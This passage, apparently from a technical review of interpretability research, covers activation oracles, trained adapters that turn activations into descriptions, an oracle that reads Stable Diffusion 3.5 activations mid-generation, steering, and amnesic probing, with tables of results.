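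Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to supply a fact such as their favourite food. Open models scored about 5% without oracle training and about 14% with it, while Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracle must have drawn on information that fine-tuning had left in the activations, because the prompt didn't include the facts. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle still missed most of what they had learned.

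Progress since then seems to have been slow. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, the number of layers and the injection formula. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became more pleasant to use.

### Training only the adapter

Pepper and colleagues leave the language model frozen and train f. This makes f a connector, but one that leads from the middle of a model back to its own input. The training data are pairs of a vector h and a label y, which came from two sources:

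- Directions from sparse autoencoder dictionaries. Each had a short label that a language model had written after seeing texts that activate it.
- Topic vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia articles. The researchers ran "Tell me about [topic]" through the model, took the activation at the end of the prompt, and subtracted the average over all topics. Another model wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic.

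They scale h to length 1, apply f, and insert the result into the prompt. As in LiMBeR, they train only the adapter, using the cross-entropy on the correct text, which here is the label. The loss depends on the probability the model gives each label token after the preceding ones, so the model doesn't generate any text during training.

The losses below are for labels that the adapter did not train on, with Llama-3.1-8B. UVᵀ is the low-rank part:

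| Adapter | Formula | Trained numbers | Loss, dictionary entries | Loss, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale | αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scalar affine and rank 64 | αh + UVᵀh + b | about 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Full matrix | Wh + b | about 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

A loss of 4.834 means that the model assigned the tokens of the correct label a geometric mean probability of about 0.8%. This probability is about 17% at a loss of 1.787 and about 20% at 1.619.

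### What one constant vector contributes

The losses on dictionary entries show where the bias's 85% share of the improvement comes from. From the identity to the best adapter, the loss falls by

4.834 − 1.619 = 3.215

Adding the bias to the scaled activation accounts for

4.543 − 1.787 = 2.756

The ratio is 2.756 / 3.215, or about 86%, which Pepper and colleagues round to 85%. Learning the scale contributes 9% and the low-rank part 5%.

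A constant vector can produce a gain like this without making the descriptions more accurate. If most labels start with "references to", a bias that makes the model start that way lowers the loss on all of those labels, even when the model describes the activation wrongly.

The calculation isn't a perfect separation, because Pepper and colleagues did not train a bias alone. The bias b may also help the frozen model use αh, and that gain would depend on the activation. But another of their adapters is close to a constant. It computes UVᵀh + b with rank 4, so it passes on only four numbers about each activation. It reduced the loss to 2.002, which achieved 88% of the total improvement.

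Setting h to zero showed what the bias does. The adapter trained on one dictionary then produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", while the one trained on topics described a Russian opera composer. Each output is typical of the labels its adapter was trained on.

A further experiment separated the form of the description from its content. Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, then multiplied the activation by a scale s before applying the adapter:

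f(sh) = sαh + b

At a small s the bias dominates, and at a large one the activation does.

| Scale s | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activate the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

With too little of the activation, the descriptions have the right form but are generic, and with too much they lose the form and eventually the meaning. At a scale of 5.5, the description of the event-handling entry was about the prepositions "on" and "at".

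The test on unseen topics showed that the adapter also conveys what is specific to each activation. It compared each generated description with about 50,000 topics. The full-matrix adapter scored 93.7%, compared with 1.3% without training. Both scores come from the best of six tries at different scales, and picking the best try requires knowing the right answer. With a single try, the scores were 82.9% and 0.04%, which is still a clear difference.

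The descriptions can be better than the labels the adapter learned from. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 69.7% of the texts written from the adapter's descriptions activated the right entry, compared with 50.0% for the original labels. A language model wrote each original label in one attempt, and the adapter may average out the mistakes, much as a regression line can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. The advantage is smaller in a fairer comparison, against the best of the original label and five paraphrases (60.4%). On Gemma-2-9B there was no advantage (38.9% against 39.1%).

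### Why the full matrix works for topics but not for dictionary entries

The full matrix had the lowest loss on topics. On dictionary entries it did worse than the rank-64 adapter, although its training loss fell to 0.64. It had largely memorised its training labels, giving their tokens a probability of about 53%, compared with only 17% for tokens of new labels.

Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference to how many directions the vectors occupy. About 200 dimensions account for over 90% of the variation among topics, while the dictionary entries spread over nearly all 4,096.

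Suppose, for example, that the training vectors are (1, 0, 0) for taxis and (0, 1, 0) for buses. If the vector for vans is (0.5, 0.5, 0), training has determined the matrix's output. If it is (0, 0, 1), the output is the matrix's third column, which no training example has affected. The scalar affine adapter doesn't have this problem, because it scales all directions by the same factor.

Real data are less extreme. One of the dictionaries has 45,418 labelled entries, about 11 for each of the 4,096 dimensions. The topics have about 250 labelled examples for each of their 200 main dimensions and use only 200 × 4,096, or about 820,000, of the matrix's entries, which leaves much less room for memorising.

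The number of labels was another possible explanation, since each topic had about 17 descriptions but each dictionary entry had only one. Pepper and colleagues tested this by training on one label per topic, and the loss on new topics kept falling. They also gave each dictionary entry six labels, and the full matrix still overfitted. These results rule out the number of labels but not their quality, since the dictionary labels were also noisier. Training on dictionary entries from only a few hundred dimensions would be a more direct test.

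A bigger adapter also ties the descriptions more closely to the kind of vector it trained on:

| Adapter | Trained on | Right topic first | Texts that activate the dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Scalar affine | Topics | 79.4% | 39.3% |
| Full matrix | Topics | 93.7% | 22.1% |
| Scalar affine | Dictionary | 8.7% | 46.1% |
| Scalar affine and low rank | Dictionary | 0.8% | 44.6% |

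The full matrix trained on topics worked best on topics, but on dictionary entries it did worse than no training. For a kind of activation without labels, the scalar affine adapter seems the safer choice. It is also fairly insensitive to depth. One such adapter trained on all 32 layers together did slightly better than 32 separate ones (65.7% against 64.7% in another version of the dictionary test).

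Activations from ordinary use are harder to describe because they encode many things at once. Pepper and colleagues used questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. The model answers "Athens" without naming Plato, and they checked whether a description of any activation along the way mentioned him. With a scalar affine adapter trained on topics, the descriptions mentioned the intermediate entity for 91.0% of 500 questions, compared with 56.4% without training. Linear probes trained for the purpose identified it for 85.6%.

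That result is weaker than it sounds, because a question counted as a success if one of about 6,400 descriptions, from 32 layers, 20 positions and 10 samples, mentioned the right name. On the questions where both the trained and the untrained method succeeded at least once, only 4.3% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the right name, compared with 0.4% without training. The adapter helps a great deal, but somebody who didn't already know the answer would have to find Plato among thousands of other suggestions.

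### Freezing the interpreter or fine-tuning it

Pepper and colleagues also trained oracles with rank-4 updates on the same data, and these were about as accurate as the frozen model with an adapter. The oracles identified the right topic 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the frozen model with an adapter. On dictionary entries the oracles scored slightly higher, at 62.3% compared with 59.2%, though the adapter in that comparison had only 4,097 trained parameters.

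Karvonen and colleagues switch off the low-rank update when they collect activations, so those activations come from the original model. This partly answers the objection that fine-tuning may alter the representations under study. Fine-tuning still changes the copy of the model that reads the activations, which could matter if a model is especially good at reading its own. Pepper and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them.

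The stronger argument for the small adapter is that it has little capacity to learn shortcuts. The scalar affine adapter shifts and scales all activations in the same way, so unlike a low-rank update with millions of weights, it can't learn to associate activations that represent taxis with the word "yellow".

Freezing the language model doesn't prevent it from adding details that the activation lacks. If the activation encodes a taxi but not its colour, the model may still write "a yellow taxi" because taxis in its training text were often yellow. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation: its describer starts from the same base model as the one it monitors, so the two share priors.

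Fine-tuned oracles are more flexible because they can answer different questions about the same activation. Pepper and colleagues trained their adapter with a single question about meaning. They suggest training adapters on varied questions, which would let the user ask about colour or position separately while keeping the model frozen.

Both approaches need labels or questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, need far fewer. One model describes the activation h in words, and a second model R tries to rebuild h from the description alone. As *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, after a supervised start the describer trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher when the error is smaller:

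reward = −‖h − R(description)‖² / d

where d is the number of entries in h. A description earns nothing for sounding like a typical label unless this helps to rebuild the vector. The price is that the describer's weights change, along with a much more complicated training procedure.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an adapter and a fine-tuned decoder turn the activation into text without seeing any question. A different model then answers questions from that text.

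### Vision-language and audio models

A limited literature search found no study that trains a describer of this kind on the activations of a vision-language or audio model. Yamamoto and colleagues, who built an oracle for a diffusion model, also write that such methods are largely unexplored in vision. Two papers on speech models use methods that do not generate descriptions. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reads activations with the logit lens, LatentLens and linear probes, and *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) uses the logit lens.

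The closest work on vision-language models is *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, in which Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that a model uses to read printed words in pictures. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from one position to another. When they forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing instead of a word, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers".

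Each head multiplies what it copies by two matrices, W_V and W_O. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the top 10% of heads:

M = Σ W_O W_V

They then applied the logit lens to Mh instead of h. Like a trained adapter, M converts an activation into a form that the model can put into words, but it consists entirely of weights the model already has, so it can't have learned anything from labels.

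This lens gave sensible words for visual tokens from the first layer onwards. On the test Krojer and colleagues used for LatentLens, it scored about the same as LatentLens on most models and 40.5 points higher on Llava-Next-34B, where LatentLens works badly. These results are further evidence that visual content is readable in early layers. However, the lens outputs only single words, so for a patch showing a green taxi it might output "taxi" or "green" but not "the taxi is green".

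A trained adapter might produce that statement. Written descriptions of image regions, which already exist in large numbers, could supply the pairs. The main obstacle is probably the component that all visual tokens share. In the earlier invented example, the visual token for a taxi was 10m + c, where m is common to all visual tokens and c is the part about taxis. Scaled to length 1, it is

(10m + c) / √101

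which is almost entirely m, so an untrained description would probably be about images in general. A scalar affine adapter could remove the shared part with its bias. If b = −10αm/√101 + b₀, then

αh + b = αc/√101 + b₀

Only the taxi part and a constant remain. The resulting vector is short, so α would have to be about ten times larger than usual to compensate. Subtracting the average first would have the same effect, as Pepper and colleagues did for topics and Huang and Wang did for visual tokens. Real visual tokens may not have such a simple structure.

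As with probes, the training and test pictures would also need to include plenty of green taxis.

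## Answering questions about an image while it is being generated

An activation oracle for a diffusion model is unusual because it answers questions about a picture that isn't finished yet. For example, the prompt "a taxi outside a hotel" doesn't mention colour, but the taxi in the finished picture will have one. If an oracle names that colour while the picture is still mostly noise, it has either found the colour in the activations or guessed correctly. Yamamoto and colleagues trained such an oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They also used it to change pictures and to look for the parts of the diffusion model that affect particular attributes.

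### Which parts they trained

They generated 512 × 512 pixel images in 28 denoising steps and recorded the activations of blocks 8, 14 and 20 at steps 6, 13 and 21. In the formula zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε, the proportion of noise σₜ is about 0.91 at step 6, 0.77 at step 13 and 0.47 at step 21.

Each recording covers a 32 × 32 grid of patches, with 1,536 numbers per patch. A connector shrinks this grid before it reaches the language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its convolutional layers combine each patch with its neighbours and reduce the grid to 8 × 8, so each of the resulting 64 vectors represents roughly 16 patches. A final matrix gives these vectors the same number of dimensions as Llama's word embeddings. Llama's prompt is like the one in Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, with the noise level added. The 64 vectors replace the embeddings of the prompt's question marks, after being rescaled to the same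 length.

| Part | Trained parameters |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None |
| Llama's original weights | None |
| Connector | 29.6 million |
| Rank-64 updates on all of Llama's linear layers | 167.8 million |
| Total | 197.4 million |

About 85% of the trained parameters are inside Llama, where they could store a lot about what such pictures usually contain. For the first 1,000 training steps, Yamamoto and colleagues trained only the connector, because Llama might otherwise have learned to ignore vectors that were still meaningless. They trained a separate oracle for each of the three denoising steps, and each took about nine days on one graphics processor. Each oracle also works at neighbouring denoising steps, but is less accurate at steps further away.

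### Two kinds of question

The training set came from 500,000 prompts, with one picture for each. Most of the prompts came from public collections. A language model wrote another 77,741, with instructions to leave out details such as a person's age or the time of day.

GPT-5.6 Luna, another language model, then wrote up to five question-answer pairs for each picture, 2,499,010 in total. About a million were "prompt questions", whose answers are in the prompt. The other 1.5 million were "implicit questions" about details visible in the picture but not specified in the prompt, such as the colour of the taxi.

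Questions with guessable answers are useless for this purpose, so Yamamoto and colleagues gave Luna each picture-specific question again without the prompt or picture. They discarded a prompt question if Luna answered correctly with at least medium confidence, but discarded an implicit question only if it did so with high confidence. The filter removed 76,155 prompt questions and 12,623 implicit ones, so more of the guessable questions probably survived among the implicit ones.

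### Reading a picture at step 6

The test used 1,000 new prompts and 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, a vision-language model of similar size, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, answered the same questions from a preview of the picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 predicts the difference between noise and picture, v = ε − z₀, instead of the noise alone. At any step this gives an estimate of the finished latent,

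ẑ₀ = zₜ − σₜv̂

where v̂ is the prediction. The diffusion model's decoder turns ẑ₀ into the preview.

The percentages of correct answers at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash, were:

| What the answering model received | Prompt questions | Implicit questions |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Shuffled activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Preview (vision-language model) | 24.0 | 43.5 |
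| The right activations (oracle) | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The shuffled activations are the best baseline because they give the oracle normal input from the wrong picture. The correct activations score 33.1 points higher than this baseline on prompt questions and 29.1 points higher on implicit ones. With 3,000 questions, the sampling error is only about a point, so activations at step 6 clearly contain a lot of information about the finished picture.

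The oracle also beat the vision-language model at steps 13 and 21, but this is weaker evidence that the activations contain more information than the preview. The oracle had trained on about 2.5 million questions of the same style, with activations from the step being tested, whereas the vision-language model was an ordinary one given a blurry preview. Training the vision-language model on previews with the same questions would make the comparison fairer.

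### Could the prompt give the answers away?

The activation for the correct image also carries information about that image's prompt. If the prompt mentions a polar bear, an oracle that reads "polar bear" from the activation can guess that the background is snow. The filter would not detect this, since Luna received the question without the prompt.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested two baselines that received the prompt: Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt alone, and the vision-language model with both the prompt and the preview. Both answered roughly 80–90% of the prompt questions correctly, well above the oracle's 55.3% at step 6, so the oracle recovers only part of what the prompt states. But on implicit questions, the oracle did better than both baselines at every step tested.

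This makes it unlikely that the oracle only reads the prompt and applies common sense. It could still be combining the prompt with what it learned about Stable Diffusion's typical outputs from half a million pictures. The prompt baselines can't rule this out, because they had no such training. A stricter control would train the same Llama, with the same low-rank updates, on the prompts and questions without any activations.

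Another solution is to keep the prompt constant. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated many pictures from one general prompt, such as "a photo of a person", and trained linear probes to predict details that the prompt leaves open, such as gender. Since every picture had the same prompt, a probe could only do better than always guessing the most common answer by using information about the individual picture. One could test the oracle in the same way by generating pairs of pictures from "a taxi outside a hotel" with different starting noise, keeping the pairs in which the taxis differ in colour, and checking whether the oracle's answers differ too.

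The scoring has a related weakness, because Luna both wrote the reference answers and judged the oracle in the main experiments. Gemini's verdicts agreed with Luna's on 92% of the oracle's answers to prompt questions and 90% of its answers to implicit ones, so the result doesn't depend on how one judge treats wording. But both judges compared the oracle's answers with Luna's reference answers without seeing the picture. If Luna had mistaken a green taxi for a yellow one, both would have marked "yellow" as correct. An oracle trained on Luna's answers might also learn its typical mistakes and get credit for them. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the verdicts against human judgments.

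A similar study suggests that the language model doesn't need extensive training. In *Learning to Read the Contextual Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Dahary, Sella and colleagues (2026) mainly trained the connector, using only 150,000 questions about pictures of one person. They also found substantial information about the finished picture in the diffusion model's text-side tokens at early steps, according to Yamamoto and colleagues.

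### What becomes readable when

An image's layout seems to form first. Chen and colleagues' linear probes could already locate the main object in Stable Diffusion v1 at step 5 of 15. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the main objects and their arrangement become stable in the activations from blocks 8 and 12 within about the first 30% of the process.

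Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the implicit questions into 12 categories. The oracles' accuracy rose sharply between steps 6 and 13 for colour and material (which includes surface texture), and between steps 13 and 21 for the number of objects.

Low accuracy on counting at step 6 may reflect a failure to read the number from the representations, rather than the model deciding on colours first and numbers later. The connector may encode three small birds that sit close together in one of its 64 vectors, and Llama would then have to separate them. The comparison across steps also involves three different oracles, each trained once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance in training.

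Strictly speaking, the information is almost always present. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally adds no new noise after the start, so the prompt and starting noise determine the whole picture, including the number of birds. As with raw pixels, low accuracy means only that this reader, with this training, couldn't extract the information.

Another approach is to test how long a detail can still be changed. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" partway through generation. If the finished picture shows an old person, the age could still be changed at that step. They tested about 800 descriptions on five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5.

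Style, weather, season and colour became fixed early, and age and gender usually became fixed around the middle. Accessories could be changed for longer. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding one still worked half the time when generation was nearly halfway through.

Yamamoto and colleagues consider their results consistent with these findings. Both studies find that different attributes settle at different times, but they don't match well on colour. The prompt loses its influence over colour early, while the oracle's accuracy on colour still improves a lot after step 6. Colour may be fixed before the oracle can read it, which would be a failure to read. The evidence for this is weak, because Sammani and colleagues asked about the colour of a table, while Yamamoto and colleagues' category also includes hats, hair and backgrounds. A prompt may also lose its influence over a colour before the activations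 show clearly which colour it will be.

### Steering a picture through the oracle

The oracle's reading scores can't show whether the diffusion model responds to the features the oracle reads. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a low-rank update on the diffusion model until the oracle gave the answers they wanted, then checked whether the pictures had changed to match.

To get pencil sketches, for example, they asked the oracle "What medium is the image made in?" The desired answer a⁺ was "Pencil." and the undesired one a⁻ was "Photography." If ℓ(a) is the average log-probability that the oracle gives to each token of an answer, the loss over three such questions is

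L = (1/3) Σₙ ln(1 + exp(ℓ(aₙ⁻) − ℓ(aₙ⁺)))

The question adds about 2.1 to the sum if ℓ is −3 for "Pencil." and −1 for "Photography.", and about 0.13 if the values are swapped. A second term penalises changes in the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is. The oracle reads only block 20 at step 6, and the derivatives pass through the oracle into a rank-16 update on the diffusion model's attention layers.

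This could well have failed, because the update could have found unusual activations that make the oracle answer "Pencil." while the picture remains a photograph. A stitching layer can similarly produce the right class through unusual activations.

They compared the method with two others. One put the vision-language model and its preview in place of the oracle. The other, Concept Sliders, trains a low-rank update from a pair of contrasting phrases. Because a method can always succeed by replacing the whole scene, they limited the average change in the picture, as measured by DreamSim, a learned distance that is 0 for identical pictures. The success rate is the share of pictures in which Luna saw the attribute:

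| Largest average change allowed | Oracle | Concept Sliders | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.406 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 0.4 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.312 |

Each rate covers 256 pictures, from 32 prompts for each of eight attributes. At the tightest limit, the oracle succeeded on 104 pictures and Concept Sliders on 43. The oracle had the highest rate for seven of the eight attributes. For the other, a minimal composition with a plain background, its rate was 0.31, compared with 0.44 for Concept Sliders and 0.41 for the vision-language model.

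The oracle's large lead at the tightest limit may be exaggerated. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths between 0.5 and 4 for the updates trained through the oracle, but only 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Concept Sliders. On pencil sketches, the success rate of Concept Sliders went from 0 to 0.50 to 0.88 as the limit rose, so a strength between the ones they tried might have worked under the tightest limit. At the loosest limit, the oracle's overall lead is only 5.4 points. They also chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts they used for scoring, though this applies to all three methods.

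Even a modest success rate would be good evidence that the oracle responds to features that matter for the picture. The vision-language model, by contrast, never succeeded on more than 3% of the pictures for ink drawing, anime and pencil sketch, and for minimal composition it replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display. But steering doesn't show how the unmodified model chooses a style, because the update adds something new to the model that may work differently from the model's own mechanism.

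### Swapping parts of the diffusion model

A more direct test uses activations that the model produces by itself. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as "red door" and "blue door". They estimated how much each of 1,375 components contributes to the difference in the oracle's answers. The components were attention heads (with separate scores for what they copy from image tokens and from text tokens), attention biases, and the feed-forward networks (MLPs) in blocks 0 to 20.

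For each picture they computed

M = ℓ("red") − ℓ("blue")

using the oracle's own answers, and gave component c the score

score(c) = (w_red − w_blue) · ḡ

Here w_red and w_blue are the component's outputs in the two generations, and ḡ is the derivative of M with respect to that output, averaged over 32 inputs between the two. If the output differs by (2, 0) and ḡ is (0.3, 5), the score is 0.6. The second entry of ḡ doesn't affect the score because the second entry of the output is the same in both generations.

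The score is only an estimate, so they tested it. They generated the red door again but replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components with those from the blue-door generation at all 28 steps. The swap succeeded if Luna then saw a blue door. The success rates over five attributes, with 16 pairs each, were:

| Components swapped | Chosen at random | Chosen through the vision-language model | Chosen through the oracle |
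|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.562 |
| 8 | 0.087 | 0.388 | 0.650 |
| 16 | 0.087 | 0.588 | 0.812 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.600 | 0.863 |

Four of the 1,375 components were enough to change the attribute in 45 of 80 pairs. The oracle's advantage over the vision-language model came mainly from render style, where its choices of four components succeeded on 50% of pairs compared with 6%, and wetness, where they succeeded on 62.5% compared with 12.5%. Both scored 50% on the main subject, and they were nearly equal on door colour. Perhaps the preview at step 6 already shows the subject and door colour but not the style or wetness.

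The swaps have one confound. The two generations differ in only one attribute, so anything that makes the first picture more like the second also tends to transfer that attribute. The MLP in block 0 scored highly for every attribute at every step, and it processes the picture in progress. Replacing its output at all 28 steps may copy in much of the other picture. The high scores would then show that the component carries the picture, but not that it has a special role in choosing the colour of a door.

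A further experiment partly answers this objection. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the steering but attached the update to only eight components. These were the top eight for the attribute in question, the top eight for a different attribute, or eight at random. The success rates, on 200 pictures each, were:

| Intended change | Random | Top eight for another attribute | Top eight for this attribute |
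|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 0.095 | 0.245 | 0.330 |
| Dry to wet | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.120 |
| Vivid colours to greyscale | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Photograph to oil painting | 0.190 | 0.275 | 0.595 |

For greyscale and oil painting, the attribute's own components clearly worked better than those for another attribute. For the door and wetness, the gaps of 8.5 and 5.5 points are about as large as chance could produce with 200 pictures. Some components therefore seem specific to an attribute, at least for attributes that affect the whole picture.

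For the attributes they cover, these interventions are evidence that the diffusion model uses the information the oracle reads, as well as containing it. For example, the oracle can predict that a picture will be an oil painting, and changing the components it identifies often changes whether the picture looks like one. Nobody has tested such interventions for the number of objects or their positions, so for those attributes the oracle's answers are evidence only that the information is present.

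The component scores also changed during generation, with attention heads contributing less through text tokens at later steps. This suggests that the model relies on the prompt mostly in early steps and on the picture it has already formed in later ones. Since each step had its own oracle, this trend could partly reflect differences between the oracles. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces influences between features inside another image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], found the same trend without an oracle. For all 20 features it followed over four denoising steps, the share of influence from the image side was higher at the end than at the start.

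The oracle's other results have no such check from a second model. Yamamoto and colleagues trained each oracle for one diffusion model, with one language model and one random seed, and say they have not verified whether the findings hold more widely.

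## Changing representations to test what the model uses

A probe can read a property from numbers that the model does not use. Suppose two entries of an activation both record whether a taxi is green. The first is exact, but the next layer multiplies it by zero, so the model's answer depends on the second, which is noisier. A probe trained on labels will still put most of its weight on the first entry, which predicts the labels better.

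Researchers test what the model uses by removing a property, adding a direction or training a low-rank update, then watching the output.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the activations of the text model BERT and measured whether it got worse at predicting words. If w is the weight vector of a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, the projection

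h̃ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

deletes the part of h that the probe reads. In the taxi example, this would delete little more than the first entry, and the colour would still be readable from the second. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe could do no more than one point better than always giving the most common answer.

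Deleting many directions damages a model whatever they encode, so a control deleted the same number at random. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Property | Probe | Directions deleted | Words, before | Words, property deleted | Words, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
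| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59.3% of the time, but deleting that information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information was very harmful. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is weaker because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random did almost as much harm as deleting grammatical relations.

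A null result applies only to the layer and task tested. These deletions came just before the output, so earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. The model could also see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random deletion.

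Deleting a property can also remove related ones. To check for this, they added the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the deletion had removed more than intended. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated projections with two other methods intended to delete the target more precisely.

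### Adding a direction

Steering in its simplest form is

h ← h + αv

where v is a direction and α the strength of the edit. Success is the share of test cases in which the output then has the target attribute. Specificity is the share of answers about unrelated attributes that stay the same. Side effects include those unrelated answers that do change, as well as any other unwanted change, such as a new layout in a generated picture. A larger α usually raises both success and side effects, so a fair comparison sets each method to the same success rate and then looks at what else changed.

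The difference between two averages is a common choice for v. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues tested this on LLaVA in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025). To change "white" into "black", they averaged the activations of examples with each answer and subtracted the "white" average from the "black" one. Adding the difference to the activations for every test question produced 441 more "black" answers but only 98 fewer "white" ones, so most of the new "black" answers apparently replaced answers other than "white". Accuracy hardly changed on yes-or-no and number questions, but fell from 71.1% to 58.4% on all other questions.

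They made this edit at the last layer. Ignoring the final normalisation, an edit there adds a fixed amount α(u_w·v) to the score of each word w, whatever the picture shows. It can make the model output "black" without affecting how the model processes the picture. An edit that tests whether the model uses visual information has to be at an earlier layer.

### Linearising the model's own answer

Decoder-as-a-Probe (de Senneville and colleagues) edits the visual tokens before they enter the language model, and it finds the directions for these edits without training. The language model already turns visual tokens into an answer, so a matrix that approximates this computation, built from averaged derivatives, is a probe for what the question is about. The Jacobian lens also uses averaged derivatives, but for words in general instead of for one question.

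With the question fixed, let f(V) be the activation from which the model reads its answer, given the visual tokens V = (v₁, …, v_N). For a slightly different picture V′,

f(V′) ≈ f(V) + Σᵢ Jᵢ(vᵢ′ − vᵢ), with Jᵢ = ∂f/∂vᵢ

This needs a separate matrix for every token of every picture. De Senneville and colleagues first assume that only the n tokens covering the object matter, and that each contributes equally, so that Jᵢ = J_V/n. The sum then depends only on the object's average token v̂:

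f(V′) ≈ f(V) + J_V(v̂′ − v̂)

Averaging over pictures leaves a single matrix J = E[J_V], along with b = E[f(V)] and v̂₀ = E[v̂]:

f(V′) ≈ b + J(v̂′ − v̂₀)

This last step also assumes that J_V and v̂ are uncorrelated across pictures. Multiplying by the unembedding vector u_w gives each word's score:

score(w) = u_w·b + u_w·J(v̂′ − v̂₀)

The first term is the same for every picture. In the colour question, it made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red". To correct this for a red taxi, the second term would have to favour "red" by more than ln 33 (about 3.5), and it is usually too weak. De Senneville and colleagues therefore drop the bias b when the question has a fixed list of answers.

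Dropping the bias term, u_w·b, causes a different problem for open questions, where any word in the vocabulary can be the answer. The matrix J passes on much more than colour, so "taxi" can rank first when the question is about colour, and some correct answers come out in Chinese. The bias term can prevent this because it is high for words that suit the question. The method therefore keeps only the 200 words with the highest u_w·b (5,000 for object names), then ranks them by the second term alone.

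With the filter, the method's first choice matched the model's own word for 32.1% of questions about the attributes used in the estimate, compared with 13.3% without it. For other attributes, the match rate rose from 14.7% to 30.3%. Adding the full bias instead raised the rate to 35.9% for attributes used in the estimate but lowered it to 7.4% for the others. Even with the filter, a linear approximation misses the model's exact word about two times in three, although many misses are close, such as "vehicle" for "car".

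### Good readers, poor handles

The main tests used Qwen3-VL-4B and VAW, a dataset of 261,000 objects in photographs with names and attributes. For object names and each of four types of attribute, de Senneville and colleagues took the four concepts with the most examples and used 16 pictures of each. The rival was a linear probe trained on the labels. To steer, they changed every token on the object:

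δ = Jᵀ(u_target − u_source)

vᵢ ← vᵢ + α‖v̂‖ δ/‖δ‖

If the linear approximation holds, this raises the target's score relative to the source's by α‖v̂‖‖δ‖, the most that any edit of the same length can achieve. For the trained probe, δ was the difference between its directions for the two concepts. The results at α = 1, in percent, were:

| Property | Reading: trained probe, 16 | Reading: Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 | Steering: trained probe, 16 | Steering: trained probe, 256 | Steering: Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 |
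|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 26.0 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 22.5 | 50.7 | 82.2 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 86.3 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 15.4 | 44.2 | 80.3 |
| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 43.8 |

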